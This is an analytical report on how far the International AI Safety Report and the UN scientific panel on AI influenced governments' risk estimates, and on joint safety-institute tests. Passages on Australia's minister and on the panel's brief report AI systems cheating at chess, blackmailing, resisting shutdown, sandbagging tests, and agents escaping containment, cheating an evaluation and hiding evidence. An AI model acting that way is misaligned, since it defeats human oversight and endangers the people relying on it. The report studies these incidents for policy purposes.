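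The dilemma is therefore much easier for anyone who already has a firm risk estimate, which the Report doesn't supply. The Report also makes no policy recommendations, though some readers find them in it. For example, IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary from a sustainable development institute, presents as a recommendation the Report's finding that several layers of safeguards work better than one.

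### Scenarios without probabilities

For the future of AI, the 2026 edition uses four scenarios that the OECD developed for 2030:

- Progress stalls. AI systems quickly do tasks that take people hours, but they remain unreliable and need a lot of help.
- Progress slows. AI systems are useful assistants that can handle longer tasks but struggle to learn new skills.
- Progress continues. AI systems work like expert collaborators and complete many professional tasks that might take a person a month.
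- Progress accelerates. AI systems match or surpass people at cognitive tasks and pursue broad goals on their own.

The writers consider all four plausible and find little agreement among experts about which is most likely. The edition quotes some probabilities for AI progress but gives none for an AI-caused catastrophe. In a pilot study, specialists in AI forecasting gave a median 20 percent chance that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two, and superforecasters gave 8 percent.

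Because the scenarios contain no probabilities, people with very different risk estimates can accept the same text. Suppose A and B agree that AI would have a 50 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if progress accelerates, and no chance otherwise. If A thinks acceleration has a 4 percent chance and B thinks it has a 60 percent chance, A's estimate of the risk is 2 percent and B's is 30 percent. The scenarios give neither of them a reason to change their estimate.

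The International AI Safety Report has good reason not to give a single figure. Such a figure would hide how much experts disagree, and critics could use it to dismiss the rest of the report. But a range of estimates from named groups of experts, like the range the report gives for AI progress, would have shown readers how their own views compared and given later editions a baseline.

### Who agrees, and about what

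In their conclusion, Bengio and colleagues report "a high degree of convergence" on core findings. They then list three findings: AI capabilities are improving faster than many experts anticipated, the evidence for several risks has grown substantially, and current ways of managing risk are improving but insufficient.

Like the 2023 statement on extinction risk, these findings are compatible with almost any risk estimate. Just before claiming convergence, the International AI Safety Report lists what contributors still disagree about: how fast AI will improve, how severe the risks may become and whether current safeguards will prove adequate. Anyone estimating the risk needs answers to those questions. The last disagreement also limits the third finding, because contributors may agree that safeguards fall short today while disagreeing about how much harm will result.

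The convergence is among contributors, not governments or AI companies. The contributors' views on AI risk vary fairly widely. Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who have warned that AI could cause human extinction, were senior advisers. So was Arvind Narayanan, a prominent critic of such warnings, and his frequent co-author Sayash Kapoor was one of the writers. Agreement among these people means more than agreement among people who already thought alike. However, the disclaimer states that the Report does not necessarily represent the views of any individual contributor, so we can't assume that each of them endorses every finding.

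Earlier editions emphasized disagreement more. Computer Weekly's *Report highlights disagreement among experts on AI safety* treated disagreement as the main news from the 2024 interim report. In the January 2025 edition, the contributors wrote that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". A reader could conclude that experts came to agree more over the following year.

The change in wording doesn't establish that disagreement has narrowed. The 2026 edition covers fewer subjects, which leaves less to disagree about. The group of contributors also changed. Bengio's *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* lists more than 70 for the interim report, while the first full edition had 96 and the second more than 100. The report also doesn't include a count of how many contributors accept each core finding. Bengio could measure convergence with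 little effort by asking every contributor to estimate the probability of the same few harms at the start and end of each edition, and publishing the answers without names.

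## Did governments change their view after the International AI Safety Report?

The United States, China, the United Kingdom, the European Union, India and Australia all nominated experts for the first full edition of the International AI Safety Report. None of them appears to have changed a stated risk estimate because of it, but none had a precise estimate to change. All six had agreed at Bletchley in 2023, more than a year before that edition appeared, that AI poses a potentially catastrophic risk. Their statements since the 2026 edition are no easier to convert into a probability.

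| Government | Position since February 2026 | Highest level of effect with good evidence |
|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | Did not back the 2026 edition; asks developers for voluntary access to unreleased models | Endorsement in 2025, not repeated in 2026 |
| China | Nominates an expert; promotes its own AI cooperation body | Endorsement |
| United Kingdom | Welcomes the Report; promises to legislate "where necessary" | Endorsement |
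| European Union | Calls for an independent scientific baseline | Endorsement |
| India | Nominates an expert; hosted a summit on AI's "impact" | Endorsement |
| Australia | A minister uses the Report's findings to argue that misaligned AI threatens public safety | Restatement |

Endorsement means little in most of these cases. Aryamehr Fattahi (2026), writing for the think tank BISI, described the 2026 edition as backed by over 30 countries. The press release carried by PR Newswire had a narrower claim, that the backing came from the Expert Advisory Panel, whose nominated members only comment on drafts. So a government backs the Report by nominating a panel member and letting its name be listed.

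### Why the United States withdrew its backing

The first edition and both updates that Bengio issued in autumn 2025 each listed 30 countries with a nominee on the panel. By February 2026 the list had fallen to 29 and no longer included the United States. Bengio confirmed that American officials had commented on earlier versions and then declined to sign the final one, so they probably made the decision between November 2025 and early February 2026. The Commerce Department, whose official had been the nominee in 2025, did not respond to a request for comment, and no public explanation has followed.

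The United States may have declined to back the 2026 Report because the administration was leaving international bodies in general. The country left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January 2026, at about the same time. President Trump had ordered both departures on his first day in office a year earlier, before any draft of the 2026 edition existed. The Biden administration had chosen the American nominee for the first edition, which came out nine days after Trump took office. The US position changed mainly because a new administration had taken over, and there is no sign that the officials who backed the first edition changed their minds.

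However, the United States is still a member of the Network. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the administration sent a White House adviser to the UN's AI meeting in Geneva in July 2026, where she spoke about adoption, economic growth and protecting liberty. In June it hosted a summit on supply chains for chips and AI, where it and 34 other countries signed a statement favouring a pro-growth approach. An administration with these priorities may not want to endorse a 220-page document about risks, even if it disputes none of the findings.

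The other possible reason is that officials disliked the Report's content. If they thought it exaggerated the danger, we would expect them to treat the most capable models as ordinary products, but by June 2026 they were not doing so. An executive order of 2 June created a classified process for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to these models before release. On 12 June the government ordered the suspension of foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models.

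These actions are only modest evidence that officials had accepted the Report's content all along, because they came four months after the refusal and new models had appeared in the meantime. The order also rules out compulsory licensing. Tanner and colleagues point out that it does not specify what the government will do with its 30 days beyond identifying which models are covered. A national security memorandum of 5 June listed adoption first among its four aims. It also ordered the government to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how it uses their products.

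The refusal is weak evidence of what the administration believes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an administration this wary of international bodies would decline to back the Report 90 percent of the time if it thought the Report exaggerated the danger, and 70 percent of the time if it agreed with the Report. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.3, so someone who began 50 percent confident that officials thought the Report exaggerated should move only to about 56 percent.

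The United States has been retreating from bodies of this kind in general and has little appetite for documents about risk, which explains its refusal at least as well as disagreement with the science does. Publishing the American comments on the drafts would help settle the question. Objections to particular findings would suggest that the content was the problem, and politics would be the likelier reason if the comments were only routine corrections.

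### The Report in Californian law

California may have made more use of the Report than the federal government has. Its 2025 law SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report publicly on safety. The law's reporting provisions cover four categories of risk and draw on both the Report and a separate report on frontier AI that the state commissioned, according to Tanner and colleagues' summary of a meeting of AI policy specialists on 23 July 2026. The summary does not name the speakers.

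If the summary is right, this is the strongest link between the Report and a binding law. The law predates the 2026 edition, so its drafters must have relied on earlier work in the series. But the Report did not persuade California's legislators to regulate, because they had already passed a stricter bill in 2024, before the first full edition came out. The governor vetoed that bill. The Report seems to have influenced which harms companies must report on much more than the decision to make them report.

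### What China's backing shows

China has nominated an expert for both editions, which shows that its government is willing to be associated with a text that treats loss of control over AI as a serious scientific question. Because the nominee only advises, the nominations do not show how likely the government thinks loss of control is.

China also has diplomatic reasons to take part. In 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and 29 countries had signed the founding agreement by the end of July 2026. Supporting an international scientific report helps China present itself as a champion of multilateral cooperation, particularly while the United States is staying away.

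The Report may have influenced China more through people who worked on it than through official endorsement. Zeng Yi, China's nominee to the panel that advised Bengio on the first edition, later co-led a similar project, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. Its contributors included staff from major Chinese companies such as Alibaba Cloud, Ant Group and Baidu. But Zeng was worried about AI well before he joined the panel, and in 2023 he signed the one-sentence statement on extinction risk, so he would probably have done this work anyway.

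Speakers at the July meeting also said the Report had influenced Chinese law. They said its three risk categories (malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks) appear in Chinese AI law and are shaping work on tracking harms. Tanner and colleagues do not identify the law, and a government can adopt these categories without accepting anyone's estimate of the risks in them.

The speakers disagreed about whether Chinese leaders have become more worried. Some thought policymakers in Beijing would take catastrophic risk seriously only after seeing evidence of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. Others thought recent American actions and new models had already begun to change those policymakers' minds. Neither group credits the Report in the summary.

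### The United Kingdom and the European Union

Britain commissioned the Report because its government was already concerned about advanced AI, so British support is more a cause of the Report than an effect of it. When the 2026 edition came out, Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, welcomed it as a source of evidence for making "the right decisions", PR Newswire reports. He did not repeat any of its findings. His government pays for the Report's secretariat, so he was always likely to welcome it.

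House of Lords debates offer a better comparison, because peers asked the government about severe risk shortly before the edition came out and again on the day it was published. On 26 January 2026, the government answered that people still debated what superintelligence means and whether it is achievable, according to Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). On 3 February, Lord Leong, answering for the government, told peers that some experts believe AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030, with significant effects on the economy and national security. The second answer is more concrete, but it still describes the views of some experts without giving the government's own.

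In the 3 February debate, Lord Tarassenko, an independent peer, cited the Report's finding that AI capabilities are improving faster than anticipated, and asked whether the government would therefore set up a group of experts to investigate the effects (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Leong replied that UK AISI had run more than 30 tests of frontier models in the previous couple of months, but he did not mention the Report or take up the proposal.

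Another peer asked whether Britain might copy California and require developers to publish assessments of catastrophic risk. Leong responded by discussing investment and training in AI skills. Ministers rarely make new commitments in a short question session, so his answers are weak evidence that the Report had no effect, but they show that the government preferred to cite its own testing.

By June Britain's position had changed little. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister listing bilateral programmes, the AI summits, the G7, the United Nations and the national security institutes as ways Britain works with others on AI. The list did not include the Report, which Britain had founded.

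In the EU, the Report's influence is most likely to appear in the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to meeting the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Two of the Report's leaders helped chair the drafting of the Code's safety chapter. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) lists Bengio as chair and Daniel Privitera as a vice-chair of the same working group. The Code appeared in July 2025, about six months after the first edition of the Report.

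The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the text of the Code. Developers who sign must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. This list overlaps heavily with the severe harms that the Report covers, but the Code bases it on "international approaches" and on provisions of the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024. The chairs write that the European Commission appointed them nine months before they finished. That puts their appointment around October 2024, when only the interim version of the Report was out. Bengio would very likely have raised the same dangers if he had never chaired the Report, so the overlap is weak evidence that the Report influenced the Code.

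The Code requires risk estimates, which the Report lacks. Each developer must estimate the probability and severity of harm from every systemic risk it identifies, either in numbers or in words such as "moderate", and send the results to the EU's AI Office, generally by the time it puts the model on the market. If companies do this for successive models, European officials will have a series of risk estimates from the same developers. Outsiders may not see much of this, since the Code requires companies to publish only summaries, and only where necessary.

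In its statements since the 2026 edition, the EU has supported the idea of shared evidence without saying how large it thinks the danger is. Roberto Viola, a senior Commission official, told the Geneva meeting that the world needs a credible and independent scientific baseline, and he warned against a race to the bottom. That summer the EU postponed the AI Act's obligations for "high-risk" systems by 16 months. Those obligations mostly concern the use of AI in areas such as hiring and education, so the delay is weak evidence that the EU had become less worried about a catastrophe.

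### India and Australia

India's nominee for the first edition was Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. The second edition came out 13 days before India opened its AI summit, and the writers hoped governments would discuss it there. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio said he did not expect the meeting to produce treaties but thought such events help countries coordinate informally.

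India settled on the theme and agenda of its summit before the second edition of the report appeared, so they were not a response to its findings. India chose the word "impact" where earlier hosts had used "safety" and "action", and Fattahi describes an agenda built around people, planet and progress, with an emphasis on fair access to computing power and data.

Many other governments have similar priorities. Before the Geneva meeting, the UN collected more than 1,500 written submissions on AI. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. We can't tell from this ranking how likely governments think severe harm is. A government might put capacity-building first because it thinks severe harm is unlikely, or because it thinks the harm is quite likely but believes it can do nothing about models built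 in California or Hangzhou, and so spends its effort where it has some control.

Australia provides the best evidence that a government adopted a finding from the Report. At a safety conference in Sydney in 2026, Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, said the Report had found that risks once considered theoretical are now appearing in the evidence (*AI Safety Forum*). In his own view, an AI system that quietly pursues the wrong goals becomes a public safety issue once it screens welfare claims or manages a power grid. He compared letting such systems into critical infrastructure with letting aircraft fly without certification.

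Charlton cited the Report while explaining why Australia was funding research on alignment, or getting AI systems to do what people intend. CSIRO, the national science agency, leads that research with support from Australia's new AI Safety Institute. Liming Zhu, Australia's nominee to the Report's panel, works at CSIRO, and Charlton thanked him at the start of the speech. Nominees are supposed to promote the findings at home, and Zhu may have succeeded in doing so.

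But the speech doesn't show that the Report caused the decision. Setting up the institute had been a priority since the government released its National AI Plan in December 2025, two months before the Report's second edition. Charlton also spent much longer on individual experiments than on the Report. He described a program that won points in a boat-racing game by driving in circles, a model that cheated at chess by altering the game's files, and a model that used blackmail in 96 percent of trials in a simulated office. He could have made his argument with these examples alone. His summary of the Report's findings mentions early signs of "deception, cheating and situational awareness", a phrase that also appears in Transformer's article on the launch. His staff may have taken it from the press coverage, or they and the journalist may both have taken it from the Report.

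Australian officials were more cautious in writing. The Department of Industry summarises the 2026 edition on its website and adds that the uncertainty about AI's future shows a need for better risk management. Neither the department nor Charlton gives a probability, so their statements don't show whether Australia's estimate of the risk rose.

### A shared vocabulary, or a source for the already persuaded?

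Those who think the Report has mattered can point to the vocabulary it supplied. Speakers at the July meeting said discussions of AI risk were converging across international forums, partly because of this Report and the UN panel's first one. If Californian and Chinese rules do sort harms in similar ways, governments that disagree about how likely those harms are can still compare their risk estimates and accident records more easily. The speakers warned that incompatible incident reporting methods could make it hard to assess risk across borders, and noted that California and New York had already worked together on a definition.

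A document that no single government controls is convenient to borrow definitions from. This influence is also slow. The second edition has been out for less than a year, and writing a law often takes longer.

On a sceptical reading, governments cite the Report when it supports what they already wanted to do. The timing supports this reading, because governments were already acting on AI before the first full edition. Britain set up its testing institute in 2023. In 2024, the EU adopted the AI Act, the US government signed its first testing agreements, and California's legislature passed its first frontier AI bill. The people who see the Report as influential are mostly specialists in AI policy, who are the most likely to have read it and to think it important. Among the six governments, there is no clear case of one that doubted the danger until it read the Report.

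Both readings can be right. The Report has probably affected how some rules classify harms, but there is much weaker evidence that it has affected how likely any government thinks those harms are. That evidence is mainly one Australian speech.

Governments' actions in 2026 have followed new models and incidents more closely than they have followed the Report. The United States issued its order on frontier models in June, after a run of more capable releases. Washington and Beijing agreed in September, after the disclosures of July and August, to talk about AI and report incidents to each other. Bengio chairs the Report and had strong reason to credit it, but *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, given on 23 September 2026, called the moment a "global awakening" and linked it to AI agents that had escaped their containment and launched cyberattacks in recent months.

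The Report may still have helped. An official who read in February that models can behave differently during testing may have found the summer's incidents easier to believe. But when the government acted, it would most likely cite the incidents, leaving no record of the Report's contribution.

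## What has the UN scientific panel on AI changed so far?

There is no good evidence yet that the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has changed any government's estimate of AI risk. It has had little time, since it first met in March 2026 and published its first report that July. Governments also have no formal occasion to accept or reject what the panel writes, so a government might be persuaded without showing it.

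### How the panel came to be independent

In autumn 2025 more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the panel. Secretary-General António Guterres picked 40 of them, taking governments' nominations into account, and asked the General Assembly to appoint them. Members must disclose potential conflicts of interest, and they have promised not to take instructions from any government. UN staff help with logistics and drafting, but nobody at the UN reviews or approves the findings, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*.

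Unlike the UN climate panel and the International AI Safety Report, the UN scientific panel on AI does not submit its drafts to governments or their nominees. However, it can update the General Assembly twice a year and has offered to take on tasks that member states set.

Negotiators disagreed about how independent the panel should be. Developing countries wanted a loose link that let governments guide its administration and governance, and more say over who joined it. Richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence and largely got their way. This account comes from Tony Oweke, who negotiated for the developing countries and now writes for the Council on Foreign Relations, so someone from the other side might tell it differently. Oweke wants a balance between credibility and legitimacy, and he warns that complete isolation from governments is also a danger because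 it can make findings irrelevant to policymakers.

Both sides wanted to protect the panel from technology companies, which fund much AI research, and from the UN, whose agencies compete for money and mandates. They only partly succeeded. Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at big American technology firms. He also writes that governments were unwilling to give the secretariat to the UN's digital technology office, but that office now coordinates it, with staff from other agencies.

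Governments couldn't agree on detailed principles either, and adopted what Oweke calls a "vague" resolution that doesn't explain how the panel should set its rules of procedure. In the UN's climate and biodiversity panels, a plenary of all member states decides the rules on conflicts of interest and on preparing reports, but the AI panel has no plenary. When the Assembly appointed the panel's members, Britain's representative urged them to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements.

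The AI panel reports every year, while the older biodiversity panel takes about three years to produce an assessment and the older climate panel takes six or seven. The AI panel's thematic briefs come out even faster, but Oweke notes that they receive less scientific scrutiny.

### The vote to appoint the members

The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 of the UN's 193 member states did not vote. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, the Inquirer reports.

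The American representative, who had requested the vote, objected to the panel "as currently constituted". She called it and the planned dialogue in Geneva a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should focus on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* gives no reason for Paraguay's vote. Ukraine supported the panel but had reservations about Russia's nominee, citing his links to Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank.

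None of the American reasons concerns how dangerous AI is, so the vote is weak evidence about the administration's risk estimate.

The American position may have hardened during the preceding months. In August 2025 the Assembly adopted the panel's founding resolution without a vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records that the United States cast the only vote against a different text at that meeting, so it was willing to stand alone. The United States may instead have disliked the choice of members, although two of the 40 are American, the maximum for any country and as many as China has.

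The 117 votes in favour are also weak evidence of governments' views on AI risk, because the panel had not yet published anything. China's representative asked the panel to treat capacity-building (helping countries develop their own AI skills and infrastructure) as a "core issue". A speaker for the developing countries called for them to be fairly included in decisions about AI. These governments may have supported the panel mainly because they hoped it would help them share in AI's benefits.

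### What went into the Preliminary Report

The panel worked quickly. Its members met in person for three days and held more than 60 meetings online, and co-chair Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, said they wrote the report in about a month and a half. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) divides its findings into seven domains:

- AI science and where it is heading
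- Uses of AI in science, health, education and agriculture
- The economy
- Security, systems and the environment
- Human rights, information and democracy
- Culture, personal autonomy and child safety
- Management, governance and reliability

The panel discusses severe harm from advanced AI briefly but bluntly. It writes that people lack reliable methods for keeping highly autonomous AI systems under control, and that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents, which plan and act with little supervision, will follow instructions. It warns that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes".

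The panel defines deception as an AI system systematically misleading people or other agents about its knowledge, plans or capabilities. It reports that deception is increasingly common in practice, and that in laboratory tests AI systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. A deceptive model that can tell when it is being tested could deliberately score badly on a test of dangerous capabilities, either on its own or because a person told it to.

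The panel complains that companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and that government experts mainly receive the data developers choose to share. Drugs and aircraft go through independent assessment, but the panel says confidence in AI safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". This somewhat understates what governments do, since the American and British institutes run their own tests on some unreleased models. But the American arrangement is voluntary, so goodwill still matters there.

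Some of the panel's claims are thinly sourced. The panel supports its claim that reliable methods of control remain underdeveloped with a 2015 paper co-written by Nate Soares, the speaker at the Harvard book talk. That paper is too old to show whether such methods were still underdeveloped in 2026. The panel also says deception is increasingly common, citing only a 2024 review article. The International AI Safety Report describes newer experiments relevant to both claims, so the thin sourcing is more likely due to haste than to a lack of evidence.

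The panel gives no probability of a catastrophe. It lists subjects on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including AI's effect on jobs and how far AI would help terrorists or other private groups cause a pandemic. Loss of control is not on the list, even though the International AI Safety Report found that expert opinion on its likelihood "varies greatly". The list is only a set of examples, but a government deciding how much to spend on safety needs to know about the disagreement over loss of control more than most others.

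### What "the minimum we all agree on" means

Ressa said at the launch that getting 40 people from such different backgrounds to agree on what to include had pulled the members toward the centre, and that the most contested findings needed the most evidence. She called the report "the minimum we all agree on" and "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", according to the United Nations transcript of the briefing.

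The report's disclaimer describes only a "broad consensus", and according to it, the panel does not expect every member to endorse every point. Readers therefore can't assume that all 40 members support any particular sentence.

Ressa said that differences between nations were not the hardest part and that scientists from every region "arrived at the same place". She has an interest in presenting the panel as united, but its broad membership makes her account plausible. If she described the process correctly, a sceptic should take the findings about control more seriously than if Bengio alone had written them, because members from China, Russia, the United States and a leading AI company had a chance to object.

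The same process makes the panel's omissions hard to interpret. Members may have left out a stronger warning because the evidence was poor, or because a few of them remained unconvinced. Bengio told reporters that some people in AI companies expect AI to be designing its own successors within 18 months to two years, and that he did not know whether they were right. The report includes no such forecast, but this does not show that the panel considered and rejected it.

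Reporters at the launch also asked why the panel had made no recommendations. One asked why it had not proposed an international body to examine new models before release, noting that the US government had restored access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5 models only the night before. Bengio answered that recommendations would politicise the panel's work and damage its ability to provide evidence.

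An AFP journalist objected that climate scientists had spent decades describing a problem without getting governments to solve it. Bengio replied that scientists can argue for policies outside the panel, as he and Ressa both do. He thinks mixing the truth with preferences distorts it, citing the wrangling over the climate panel's summaries as an example.

### What governments said in Geneva

The panel's findings went to the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The meeting's themes were AI's opportunities, unequal access to AI, safety, and human rights. Guterres restated the findings most clearly, saying that people were deploying AI faster than anyone, including its builders, could keep up with. But he had set up the panel and does not speak for a government.

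The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinated preparations for the meeting, quotes few national officials in its summary, *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities*. Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's science minister, co-chaired the discussion on safety and called for countries to connect their different approaches through shared standards and evidence. Estonia's president, Alar Karis, said AI should lead people to rethink how societies work. In the summary, neither repeats or disputes a specific finding about control or deception.

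The European Commission called for a scientific baseline, which supported the kind of work the panel does, but it did not adopt the panel's conclusions. The White House adviser's remarks on growth and liberty were closer to the administration's existing priorities than to the panel's warnings about control.

The ITU summary quotes no Chinese official, but China's state news agency, Xinhua, covered the launch in *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The article quoted, without disputing it, Bengio's statement that science cannot currently guarantee AI will not cause catastrophic harm. This suggests that the Chinese government did not mind being associated with the warning. But the article was in English and drew heavily on the panel's press release, so it is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders believe.

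Organisers tend to leave disagreements out of their summaries, so a delegation may have challenged the findings without the summary mentioning it. IISD gives a similarly harmonious account, in which participants emphasised science-based collaboration. There was no vote or round of written government comments on the report, so there is no fuller record of who accepted which findings.

Governments may have paid more attention to the panel's work on the gap between countries with and without advanced AI. Bengio recalled that member states asked many questions about this gap when he and Ressa met the General Assembly on 19 June. According to the Preliminary Report, the United States has 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, China has 15 percent, and the rest of the world has the remaining 10 percent. These figures could make a government more worried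 about depending on foreign companies without changing its estimate of the risk of a catastrophe.

### The brief on the Hugging Face breach

The panel issued its first thematic brief on 21 September 2026, about two months after OpenAI disclosed the breach, which happened during a test. The brief describes about 1,200 agents exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. The agents coordinated through a software tool not designed for that purpose and gained unauthorised access to the internet.

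Most of the brief's argument depends on a distinction between incompetence and misalignment. An AI system that makes mistakes because it lacks knowledge usually improves as it becomes more capable, but one that pursues a goal its developers did not intend may become more dangerous because it gets better at reaching that goal. The panel classifies the breach as misalignment. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the panel's finding that the agents collectively set out to cheat on an evaluation and went to great lengths to hide the evidence.

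The breach is stronger evidence about loss of control than the Preliminary Report contained, because the agents reached real systems outside a laboratory. But the panel also found ordinary security failures in network isolation, monitoring, response, and the handling of passwords and other credentials. A sceptic could accept every fact in the brief and still conclude that better security would have prevented the breach. The panel replies that such fixes may stop working once agents can understand safeguards and plan around them. It does not predict a severe loss of control, but warns against treating the uncertainty as proof that AI will remain controllable.

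According to the United Nations announcement, the brief defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The International AI Safety Report uses a much stricter definition, which requires that regaining control be impossible or extremely costly. An incident that people eventually stopped could count under the panel's definition but not under the Report's. If an official's estimate of how likely loss of control is rises after she reads the brief, she may only have switched to the broader definition.

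On the day the brief came out, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway issued a declaration on keeping AI under human control. The panel may deserve little credit for it, because the countries had probably negotiated most of the text before they could read the published brief, and they had already had two months to react to the breach itself. Guterres welcomed both documents, which shows that they were useful to the same cause but not that one led to the other.

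### Whom the panel can persuade

Four of the panel's members, a tenth of the total, work for technology companies. If the panel reports only findings that nearly everyone accepts, even a few determined objectors could keep a finding out. Their employers could gain from a milder report, since alarming findings may lead to regulation. But these members also know things about AI development that outsiders do not, and a panel without them would find it harder to convince the companies.

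Joelle Barral, a Google DeepMind executive on the panel, publicly argued for restraint in discussing AI risk. On the day of the brief, a reporter asked about a former Anthropic employee's claim that AI developers believed the technology could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Barral answered that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Her employer might welcome that message, but her affiliation isn't needed to explain it. Ressa, who works for no AI company, also criticised the habit of treating AI as either an existential threat or nothing to worry about, and Bengio asked for a "global rational discussion". The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks* reports all three remarks.

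The panel has made itself harder for the US government to accept. It starts from the premise that the UN is the foremost global forum for risks of this scale, a premise the American representative had in effect rejected in February. Despite its rule against prescribing policy, it also says that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems and that a UN platform is "one promising option" for talks between governments and developers. American officials who disagree with these passages may also discount the panel's findings about control, although those findings don't depend on a UN role.

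A smaller concern is that no developing country helped pay for the panel's work. The money came from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund. These donors have no formal power over the text, but governments that wanted more influence over the panel may notice who pays for it.

A harder problem is that Bengio leads both the UN panel and the International AI Safety Report. The UN panel cites the 2026 edition of the Report seven times, including for its claims about developer goodwill and the evidence dilemma. At least one other person, Balaraman Ravindran, has worked on both. He was India's nominee for the Report's first edition and is a member of the UN panel.

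Suppose a sceptical government puts the probability of some harm at 2 percent and gives the International AI Safety Report a likelihood ratio of 3. Reading it would raise the government's estimate to about 6 percent. Reading an equally strong and completely independent report from the UN panel would then raise the estimate to about 16 percent. If the UN panel had only repeated the first report, the estimate should stay at 6 percent, and a government that treated the two as independent would end up with a figure more than twice as high as the evidence justified.

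The right figure is somewhere in between. The UN panel cites other sources for its findings on deception, and its members could have rejected the Report's conclusions. Bengio also has less power at the UN than he has over the Report, since the panel's members elected him as one of two co-chairs and he did not choose the other 39. The panel is best seen as a second opinion on much of the same evidence, which is still useful to a reader who suspects that the first opinion was only Bengio's.

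### What can be said after five months

By the end of November 2026, the UN's leadership had endorsed the panel, and its report had given governments a common text to discuss. No government has publicly adopted the panel's findings about control as its own view or said that they changed its estimates. This is unsurprising, since governments received the report less than a week before they met to discuss it. Governments have had longer to consider the International AI Safety Report, but there is little sign that it changed their estimates either.

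The panel might matter most to countries that cannot test advanced models themselves, which the panel says is most of the world, including many rich countries. Some of these governments may be forming their first estimate of the risk, but the panel does not help them turn phrases such as "may lead to catastrophic outcomes" into a probability.

The next annual report will go to a second dialogue in New York in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page. The members will have had close to a year to write it and consult outside experts. What governments said in Geneva in 2026 provides a rough baseline for judging its effect. The first real sign of influence would be if a government that talked only about growth or capacity-building in 2026 repeated the panel's findings on control as its own position in New York, particularly if no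 new incident had happened in between.

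## What have the joint tests by safety institutes shown?

The Network has run three joint testing exercises. As intended, its members learned more about how to test AI than about how dangerous it is. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) traced what each member did and found no exercise published after July 2025.

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
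|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Maths, reading and multilingual questions | Safeguards across languages; hacking skills | AI agents: information leaks and fraud; hacking skills |
| Led by | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, United Kingdom | Singapore, United Kingdom |
| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | Two for leaks and fraud, two for hacking, all unnamed |
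| Languages | 14 | 10 | 9 |
| US role | Joint leader | Helped analyse the hacking tests | None listed |

### November 2024: three teams, one model

For the pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, and other members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes advised. They used three benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. The network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* says two of them were probably too easy to tell strong models apart. This didn't matter much, because the teams wanted to see whether they would get the same scores as one another.

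The institutes' results differed at first. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the model scored 96.4 percent in the American test, 94.8 percent in the British one and 89.9 percent in Singapore's. All three teams had shown the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step, and the Americans and Singaporeans had used the same examples. After reading each other's code and transcripts, the teams traced the difference to how the software picked out the model's final answer and the limit on how much text the model could write. When Singapore corrected its test, the model's score rose to 96.2 percent.

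On another benchmark, SQuAD2.0, the scores differed because the teams prompted the model differently. The benchmark asks questions about short passages, some of which don't contain the answer, to test whether a model will make one up. The American team wrote detailed instructions, had the model reason step by step and got a score of 82.7 out of 100. The other two teams used basic instructions. The model scored 77.5 in Singapore, where it was given four examples, and 73.3 in Britain, where it was given none. All three scores are legitimate, but the American one is a better measure of what the model can do with help, and the British one of what it does without much.

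Only the American team ran the multilingual test. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. However, the team wrote its examples of step-by-step reasoning in English, which may have lowered the model's scores in the other languages.

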